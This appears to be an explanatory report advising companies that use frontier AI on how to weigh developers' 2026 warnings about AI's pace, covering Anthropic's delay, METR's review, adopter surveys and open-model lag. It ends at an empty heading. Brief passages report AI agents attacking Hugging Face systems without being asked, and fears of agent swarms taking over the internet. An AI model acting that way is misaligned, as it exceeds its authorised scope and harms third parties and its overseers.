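# How companies that use frontier AI should act on developers' warnings about its pace

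## Developers' warnings about pace and the decisions left to adopters

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Far more organisations are adopters (EU law calls them deployers), which do not train such models but use them in their own work, such as a bank that uses one to summarise loan files or a hospital that uses one to draft letters to patients. During 2026 frontier developers said publicly that capabilities were advancing faster than the means of controlling them, and some delayed or withheld models. The best-known appeal came on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him.

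IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* lists the three steps of Amodei's plan: outside evaluators inside the leading companies, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. A hospital cannot carry out any of these steps, but it still has to decide whether the model that drafts its letters may also read patient records, and whether the warning about AI's pace should change that decision.

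### Some terms

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safeguards are measures that limit what people can use the model for or what it can do, such as a filter that blocks requests for working malware. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that the developer defines in advance and that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

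An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. If someone asks for a train ticket to Leeds, an agent opens the booking site, picks the train and pays, whereas a chatbot explains how to buy the ticket.

The remaining two terms concern the adopter. A deployment gate is a point at which an AI use may start, grow or continue only if it meets stated conditions. For example, a retailer might let an agent handle complaints in one shop and extend it to the other forty only after a month without a wrongly refused refund. A permission tier defines which systems and data an agent may use, and which actions it may take, without asking a person. Companies have long set similar limits for employees, such as letting a new bookkeeper read every invoice and enter payments but not release the money.

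### Four kinds of warning

A pace warning is any statement or act by a developer that implies AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them. These warnings differ widely, and an adopter who treats them all the same way will overreact to some and miss others.

Amodei's essay is a general appeal to slow down. Adopters can learn from it how a well-placed person sees the next few years, but it leaves out nearly everything they need for a decision, including which model, use or fault is the concern. The request itself is also vague. Emilie Schario, vice-president of engineering at the software company Anaconda, told IT Brew that she could not say whether a slowdown meant no new models or more regulation, because people do not agree on what the word means. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company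 Savvi AI, argues that developers stand to gain from a pause because training costs billions, the models already on sale bring in money, and new rules would hit cheaper rivals. That motive is a reason to discount the appeal somewhat, but it does not show that the appeal is wrong.

A report that a model has crossed a capability threshold is much narrower. It specifies a model, a domain such as cyberattack, and a level. The adopter learns what the model can do when someone pushes it, perhaps with its safeguards off, but not how often it would do such a thing unasked during ordinary office work. So the same report may be urgent for the adopter's security team, who have to expect attackers with similar abilities, but nearly irrelevant to whoever decides whether the model may write product descriptions.

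Some warnings report what a model did. In the attack on the software platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. This is probably the most useful kind of warning for an adopter that runs agents, because the adopter can check whether its own systems combine similar access and tasks with the same failed or missing check. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California drew a similar lesson in PYMNTS, saying that when agents can start work by themselves, safety depends more on what they are allowed to do and who has to approve it than on how capable the model is. Incident reports tend to leave out the number of uneventful runs, however. Without that number, and without knowing how closely the conditions resembled a normal office, nobody can calculate a rate from one incident.

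Finally, a developer gives something up when it delays or withdraws a model, which makes the decision harder to dismiss as talk. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI mention in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that leading developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. If the developer doesn't explain why, the adopter knows for certain only that a model it had planned for will not arrive, or that one it relies on is going away.

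### What an adopter decides

Adopters have no say over anyone's training runs. What they do control comes down to five things:

- which model they admit, including the tools that staff bring in by themselves. A third of the respondents to a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, said that employees had used unapproved AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026);
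- what the model may touch: which files, mailboxes, payment systems and outside networks;
- who approves its actions, and which actions go through with no approval at all;
- which version runs, and who decides when it changes;
- how to stop it, which takes a switch that works and a person with the authority to use it.

Suppose a haulage company uses an agent, built on a model released last spring, to match invoices to deliveries. The agent can propose payments, and two clerks release them. The developer's chief executive then announces that the models the industry trains next year may be beyond anyone's control. The company's agent still has the same error rate, the same permissions and the same two clerks, so the announcement doesn't change whether the arrangement is sound. If the clerks were approving payments without reading them, the arrangement was already unsound, and the company could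 have found that out without the warning.

To act on the warning, the company needs a reason to think next year's model will affect its own business. The contract may allow the supplier to change the model behind the agent without asking, which is a good reason to keep the agent on its current version. The company may be about to approve a three-year plan that moves the clerks elsewhere, in which case it has good reason to require a review before the plan goes ahead. If the people who send it fraudulent invoices may get next year's abilities before it does, it has good reason to bring its security work forward. None of these reasons justifies switching off the invoice agent today.

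Conversely, slowing frontier development would not limit what companies let existing models do. If every developer paused tomorrow, the haulage company could still let its agent, running on last spring's model, release payments unsupervised next week.

### Where adopters stand

Most of the evidence on adopters' controls comes from surveys, and nearly every sponsor sells software or advice to companies with the problem its survey covers. That alone is reason for some suspicion of the numbers. The surveys also measure different things.

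ABBYY, which makes document-processing software, reports that 60% of US businesses say AI is moving faster than they can govern it, compared with 54% across six countries. Its US press release describes AI as "adapting" faster, while its global release uses "being adopted", which makes more sense and is how the trade press reported it. In the same survey, 90% of US businesses called their systems for auditing AI adequate. Both answers may be honest if managers think their controls suit the AI they already run but worry about what is coming. Still, the 60% figure measures a feeling about speed. In a survey for the data company Cloudera, only 28% of IT leaders in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said AI was advancing faster than their controls could accommodate, according to ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*. The two figures do not contradict each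 other, because the surveys differ in region, respondents' jobs and wording, but anyone who quotes the first ought to know about the second.

The consultancy EY (2026) asked about conduct, which is better evidence. In its survey, 47% of US AI leaders admitted that their organisation had bypassed its own AI governance process for urgent deployments. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, gives the sample as 202 people. With a sample that small, chance alone could move the 47% figure by about seven points either way, and the figure includes organisations that bypassed the process only once. Neely also reports two results that matter more to an adopter. Although 98% had a formal AI governance policy, 26% could not detect unauthorised agents in their own systems. Of the organisations that put deployments through formal assurance review, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed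 decisions. Companies may pick their riskier projects for review, which would inflate that number. Even so, organisations that skip review under deadline pressure appear to be skipping a step that usually finds problems.

The fullest source on how much companies use agents is the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. "Scaling" here means in at least one business function, and use within individual functions is low. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* puts IT highest at 12% and manufacturing lowest at 3%.

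Companies give the agents they do run a fair amount of freedom. A later study, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), found that 41% of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, 21% let them initiate financial transactions, and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. In the same study, 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access at once, and 52% monitored most or all of their agents live. Only 6% could monitor, detect errors and recover from them across most of their agents. ABBYY's figures were lower, with 35% of respondents having a kill switch, and 41% in the US. The wording probably explains some of the difference, since cancelling one agent's login is easier than what people picture as a "kill switch".

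Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports similar results from a survey for the consultancy Avanade. More than half of the managers surveyed said their AI could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval, and 45% believed their people used AI output without checking it.

IBM asked executives in Europe and the Middle East what their companies do when deployment gets ahead of governance. IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026) reports that 56% press ahead within agreed risk limits, and a third delay until governance is ready. Pressing ahead within limits is a respectable policy if the limits are well founded. But only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what the gaps in their AI governance could cost them, so for many the limits must be guesswork.

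| Sponsor | Who answered | When | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBYY | 1,200 senior managers at companies with 100 or more staff, six countries | 15 July to 3 August 2026 | ABBYY |
| EY | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | published 15 September 2026 | Neely |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at all levels, 97 countries | 4 May to 8 June 2026 | Tinkoff and colleagues, IDM |
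| Cloudera | 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers, 525 of them in Europe, the Middle East and Africa | September 2026 | ITWeb |
| IBM | over 3,200 senior executives, eight countries | reported 16 October 2026 | IT-Online |
| Avanade | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | reported 6 November 2026 | Help Net Security |
| EY, with Oxford Economics | 1,754 senior business and government leaders | published 3 December 2026 | EY |

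### Are adopters too slow already?

Many people who advise companies think the worry is misplaced because the typical company is nowhere near the frontier. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that most enterprise customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". The National makes a related case, citing two sources. Stanford's AI Index found that 88% of organisations used AI somewhere, but that the use of agents was below 10% in almost every business function. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis put generative AI use at 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. On this view, companies still have a backlog of useful work for the models they already have, and slower progress at the frontier would give them time to get through it.

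Lichtenberg (2026), in *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI*, presents a blunter version from Ryan McManus, head of the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors. McManus attributes the slowness partly to a shortage of skilled people and partly to self-protection, and he warns cautious companies that their competitors will not wait.

Much of this is right. A company using an older model has no reason to stop because of an appeal about newer ones, and delay has drawbacks that surveys of governance gaps don't measure. But a company can adopt AI slowly and still control it poorly. McManus's own cautionary example is Ford, which installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, so Ford hired engineers back to train the systems, and it has since returned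 to the top of the JD Power quality rankings. The problem arose without a frontier model going rogue, because Ford had removed the people who could tell when the systems were wrong. That mistake can do damage as easily with an old model as with a new one.

Some evidence also suggests that control and speed go together. In EY's December survey, the 6% with monitoring, detection and recovery in place were more willing to let agents make financial transactions without prior approval (54% against 33%) and more often counted time or cost savings among their agents' most valuable outcomes (64% against 39%). EY notes that this is a correlation. Well-run companies may just be better at both.

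The weaker part of the objection is the assumption that "older model" means "safely behind". That depends on how long strong abilities take to reach the cheap models most companies use, and here there are measurements. They concern open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. (With a closed model, customers reach it only through an interface that the developer controls.)

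Edwards and Emberson measured how far open models lag behind the best models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it outscores the older leader in at least 5% of the scores they recalculated by resampling the benchmark data. If the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. The gap in index points averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

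Epoch's figure of four months likely understates how far open models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson themselves note that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the index leaves out some of the best closed models because they are never released. On the first point, *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it adds that outside hosting services may run open models badly and so exaggerate the difference. Doubling Epoch's figure would give a gap of about eight months.

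Open models' lag in cyberattack, the ability behind much of the alarm, falls within that range. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The better one, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Opus 4.5 from the previous November on a long simulated attack against a company network. That is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten the institute measured through most of 2025. A newer entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October, gives a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3.

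The price of the same work also falls during the lag. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices, and AISI did not run the open model through its developer, so the real cost may differ. Closed developers' smaller models also catch up with their earlier, larger ones. In Epoch's table, Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, scores 156.3 and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February, scores 156.6, a difference far inside the margin of error.

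So a company that never buys a frontier model still gets a cheaper one that is close to it within the year, even if the lag is eight months. The developer of a closed model can monitor it, filter its traffic and ban abusive users, but AISI points out that nobody can apply those measures universally once a model's weights are public. An adopter that hosts an open model itself gains advantages, including private data and a version that no supplier can alter or retire, but it also has to build whatever monitoring and filters it wants.

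Attackers get the same models at the same time as adopters. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. Even a company that uses no AI has to patch its browsers. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender works against deepfake fraud, told PYMNTS that he sees new capabilities turn up in attacks on bank contact centres three to six months after they ship. For an adopter on cheap or older models, then, a report that a closed model has crossed a threshold is most useful as advance notice. The adopter has perhaps four to eight months to prepare its permissions, approvals and patching for that level of ability, or less if attackers move quickly.

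## Anthropic's calls to slow down and its own delay

Amodei followed his September appeal with a second long essay in November. Between the two, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. Within a few months it described the same technology to the general public in essays, to customers in system cards, and to investors in a prospectus. An adopter deciding how seriously to take the appeals can compare these documents for differences.

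### The September essay and the July letter

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In its full form, which no company claims to have reached, AI would design and train the next model without human involvement. Amodei fears that the process could outpace anyone's ability to understand and control the results.

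His other reason was the Hugging Face attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thinks that was only because the agents weren't capable enough. He worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Anthropic committed by itself to only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, which is to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would be able to check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a developer trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second step, common standards among developers in democratic countries, requires the other companies' cooperation and some help from governments, because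 parts of the idea are legally difficult. The third, a deal with authoritarian governments, requires a way to verify that they comply.

Amodei wants developers to take enough time over each model to make it safe, but he does not want training to stop. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to show the faults that matter, and studying them would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. Current models do show such faults, so safety researchers could now use the extra time to study them. This argument is sensible, but it is addressed to the people who train models rather than the companies that use them.

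He had already signed a shorter appeal in July. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed it, including chief scientists and co-founders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the central request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request was milder than the headlines suggested, because the signatories wanted the tools developed but did not say when they should be used. Critics replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself.

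### What Anthropic did in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of the essay outlines a possible law, and the rest describes what Anthropic is already doing voluntarily.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the delay is meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Small-scale research continues in the meantime. If the improvements are not good enough by January, Anthropic intends to wait longer.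 It had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and was moving more than a hundred others.

Amodei also announced that for 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers will not use that model to make the next generation more capable, though they may use it for safety and security work. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it is used to build another. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he recommends for everybody.

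The measure that affects customers most directly is a hold on general release. Scripps News describes it as a pause on releasing new advanced models until safety and security measures catch up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but well-documented newsletter piece, describes a narrower hold, on some newer models, until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It also notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A customer who read only that Anthropic had "paused" releases might wrongly expect its models to stay the same for a while.

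### OpenAI's version

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's sequel. In it, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how far AI may exceed people in intelligence, with the limits rising as safety methods improve. They also want developers to prove they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They think the first test should be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

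Developers need a common measure to know when a model reaches a threshold, and OpenAI's candidate is perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a long text. A lower figure means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a recent model that produced striking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a model at 0.99 is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model at 0.76 is about as unsure as someone choosing among 2.1. Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know which.

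He acknowledges that developers test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and that the measure misses the large gains that come from letting a model reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI's figures come from its internal codebase, which outsiders can't check, and as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, the proposal names neither a verifier nor a penalty. Even a perfect perplexity score would not show an adopter whether a model posts invoices to the right account.

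Amodei names AI's help in building AI as the main cause of the acceleration. OpenAI's progress also sped up steeply in 2026, but in his post Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. The cause may differ between the two companies, but an adopter should not treat it as settled across the industry.

### How fast is "drastically faster"?

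"Drastically" is vague, but Anthropic's safety policy sets a more exact threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, which Anthropic published in September, also finds no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

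The card and the essay are ten days apart and seem to conflict, but both can be true. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A chief executive can reasonably call that drastic, even though it falls short of the doubling in the card's test. The test also requires that the doubling last and that AI be the cause.

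As an outside check, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

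| 2026 | Document | How fast Anthropic's progress was | Details from |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | had not reached two years of progress in one | 80,000 Hours |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay | "drastically faster" since about the summer | Amodei |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times the earlier rate | thezvi |
| before 5 November | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
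| 5 November | METR's report | 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index | thezvi |

METR's range is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed its line. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times that rate, short of double. But thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of the METR investigators, who read the report and thought Anthropic had probably crossed the line.

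METR also compared the August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey that proved little. Anthropic's essay sounded more excitable than its risk report but was a better guide to the direction of AI development, so readers who automatically trust the drier document will sometimes be misled. Anthropic has a motive to sound worried in an essay that asks for a law, and a motive to report that it is below a threshold when crossing it would trigger obligations.

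METR's check has limits. Anthropic supplied the data, had the right to redact the report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He may be right, but outsiders now have to take METR's word for much of its assessment. The index also covers tasks that are easy to mark, so it may overstate progress on the messier work that most companies do.

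### The delay in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before the November essay. Tech Trenches quotes a passage in which the company says it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. The passage appeared among the risk factors, which describe what might hurt shareholders. If the quotation is accurate, the delay that the press reported as news on 30 November was already public. The filing is public, so an adopter who wants to base a decision on the passage can check it there instead of relying on a critic's extract.

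Tech Trenches counts the repetition against Anthropic, because the company presented the same fact as a risk before the share sale and as leadership after it. But the earlier statement also makes the delay more believable, because it appeared in a prospectus, and a company can be sued for a false statement there. Tech Trenches acknowledges this and accepts for that reason that Anthropic did postpone something.

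However, legal liability makes some statements in a prospectus more credible than others. "We delayed this training run" is a claim about the past that a court could find false. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes another risk factor, that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", which only describes what could happen. Investors are far more likely to sue over a risk that a company left out than over one it listed needlessly, so lawyers include everything, and Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages. The warning may be sincere, but its inclusion in a prospectus adds little to its credibility.

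Another part of the filing fits badly with the essays. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In September, Amodei had written that developers should pursue the same process very carefully, "if at all". Thezvi also concludes from the filing that, apart from letting in evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. The delay is a modest exception to this.

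### Reasons to discount the warnings

Tech Trenches emphasizes that Anthropic's warnings repeatedly come near a product launch or a financing event, and that the November essay came 11 days after the shares began trading. Its author admits that he cannot prove anyone planned this. A company that launches products as often as Anthropic did in 2026 will have a launch close to almost any date, so the pattern is weak evidence that the timing was deliberate.

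The share price is also weak evidence. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. Even if investors did consider the six-week delay minor, they were judging its cost to Anthropic, not whether AI is getting out of control.

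The suspicion that new rules would hurt cheaper rivals is better supported. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, but Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, could easily afford the testing, resident evaluators and waiting periods. Anthropic also asked for something different in private. In October the press obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to Congress. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt. It would also have overridden some state rules, whereas the November essay would leave states free to go further in most areas. Critics objected to the draft, and an Anthropic policy lead promised changes to the part on state law, so the company may have changed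 its mind. Still, the draft is at least as good a guide as the essay to what Anthropic will accept from a legislature.

Nobody outside Anthropic has reported seeing the original schedule for November, and the company alone decides when the security and alignment work is good enough to start. For the 14-day wait, Anthropic also decides which research makes models more capable and which makes them safer, and it has not promised to publish a log. Resident evaluators might eventually be able to check the schedule and these decisions, but thezvi, who wants much stricter rules than Amodei does, finds that developers have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

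Anthropic has also gone back on safety commitments before. Its policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case. In 2023, Anthropic promised that before it reached one level of safeguards, it would define the next, including the warning signs for it. In May 2025, it released a model under the lower level without having published the warning signs for the higher one. Anthropic answered that it had since revised the policy and that the 2023 version was out of date.

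The dropped pledge is a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's promises about what it will do next, including the January date and the 14 days, but it doesn't suggest that AI is less dangerous. If anything, a developer that drops its own limits because of competition is an example of the problem that Amodei describes. An adopter should therefore give the reassurances in these documents less weight than the warnings.

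### Reasons to heed them

Anthropic made some sacrifices as well as calling for a slowdown. WPXI reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If two rivals are three months apart, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. Anthropic also moved well over a hundred technical people to safety work, though many of them had been improving its models and there is always demand for better ones. OpenAI likewise says that its September pause in training came "at a real competitive cost".

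These costs show that Anthropic's leaders are acting at least partly out of worry, and they have seen test results that outsiders haven't. But their actions point to particular worries about stolen weights, misuse, and models that behave in ways their developer didn't intend. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Nothing about the delay suggests that the Claude models already on sale had become more dangerous for the companies using them.

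### Putting a number on it

A likelihood ratio helps keep these considerations in proportion. Pick a claim and a piece of evidence. Estimate how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true, then how probable it would be if the claim were false, and divide the first figure by the second. Evidence that would turn up just as often either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nobody's mind. For anything else, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

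posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it.

In the haulage company example, the finance manager worries that within a year the supplier will move the invoice agent to a new model whose mistakes look so plausible that the two clerks miss them. Based on past upgrades, she puts the chance at 10%. This number and those that follow are invented.

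Then she reads an essay by a developer's chief executive who says that AI is advancing too fast. She estimates there was a 60% chance of such an essay if her claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, because chief executives have many reasons to write essays. The ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so her odds go from 1:9 to 1.2:9, a probability of about 12%.

Suppose that instead of reading the essay she hires an outside tester, who runs the new model on old invoices, slips some wrong payments into the clerks' queue, and finds that the clerks miss too many. She thinks such a result is 80% likely if her claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. The ratio of 4 raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to about 31%.

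The 60% and the 50% are guesses, but the result does not depend on them much. If she had given the essay a ratio of 1.5, she would have ended at 14%. The arithmetic is useful mostly because it makes her ask whether the chief executive would have written the essay anyway.

It also makes her state the claim. METR's report is strong evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. It is much weaker evidence for the claim about the clerks, perhaps only slightly stronger than the essay, because METR never looked at invoices or at people checking them. The same report can deserve a high ratio for one claim and a ratio near 1 for another, and much confused argument about AI warnings comes from applying the high ratio to both.

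### Five warnings from one source

By December, a reader could have counted five warnings from Anthropic in six months: Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, the July letter he signed, the September essay, the October prospectus and the November essay. If the finance manager gave each a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and multiplied them, she would get about 2.5, and her 10% estimate would rise to 22%. Using this method, she could become almost certain of any claim if enough essays made it.

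Multiplying the ratios as if the warnings were independent is a mistake, because the second ratio has to be calculated with the first warning already known. Once she knows that Amodei believes AI is moving too fast, she should expect him to say so again, about equally whether or not her clerks will miss anything. The ratio for the repeat is therefore close to 1, and she stays at about 12%.

News coverage can produce the same illusion. Boston 25 News and ETV Bharat both carried the Associated Press story on METR's report, under the same headline. Someone who saw both had read one account of one investigation, which relied on data from one company.

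OpenAI's proposals are harder to judge. OpenAI has its own models and data, and Pachocki disagrees with Amodei about what caused the acceleration, so he is clearly not just copying him. But both companies would benefit from rules that favor the leaders, and both were reacting to the same incidents. The proposals therefore deserve a value above 1, but a lower one than if the two companies had nothing in common. The July letter is similar, since its 1,100 signers work at the same few companies and largely read the same things.

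An item in the sequence deserves fresh weight when it brings new facts. The delay did, because nobody outside the company had known that Anthropic would give up time. METR's report did too, because its investigators formed their own judgement and were free to disagree with Anthropic, as they did about the August report.

### Moving the review forward

A rise from 10% to 12% is small, so it should change only decisions that were already close. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plausible mistakes would cost the haulage company £100,000, and that a review of the agent has an even chance of preventing the loss. The review is worth £5,000 at 10% and about £5,900 at 12%, so if it costs £5,500, it is worth doing only after the essay. Switching the agent off would prevent the whole loss but cost £40,000 in extra clerks' time, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 40%.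 The probability is only 12% after the essay and 31% after the failed test. After the failed test, the company would do better to retrain the clerks or keep the old model.

METR's estimate gives some idea of how much sooner companies should review their AI. If models improve twice as fast as before, a company that reviews its AI once a year would have to do so every six months to face the same amount of change each time. At METR's lower figure of 1.3 times, the interval would be about nine months, and at 3 times it would be four. These intervals may be too short for most adopters, because the estimate includes models that Anthropic had not released, and thezvi grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. Six months seems about right for a company that adopts each new Claude model soon after release. A company that stays on a fixed version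 can tie its review to the next upgrade.

Customers of Anthropic also shouldn't assume that the delay gives them until January. The delayed training run is for a model that does not exist yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that had finished training between July and October and were unreleased when METR reported. Anthropic could release any it is still holding back as soon as it is satisfied with its misuse filters, long before the delayed model is ready.

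## Claude Mythos Preview and the banks

Months before it postponed a training run, Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it had turned out to be exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. This warning was much more specific than anything in Amodei's essays, and it created work for banks that had never used the model, including many that could not get access to it.

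Anthropic announced on 7 April, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it was offering the model to a limited group so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. It named eleven outside partners, of which JPMorganChase was the only bank, and mentioned over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Press reports usually put the total at about 40.

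Anthropic said the model had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In April, outsiders could check only a handful of flaws, including these two, which the maintainers had already fixed, and had to take the rest on trust. For many of those, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which would let it prove later what it had known.

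### How the authorities responded

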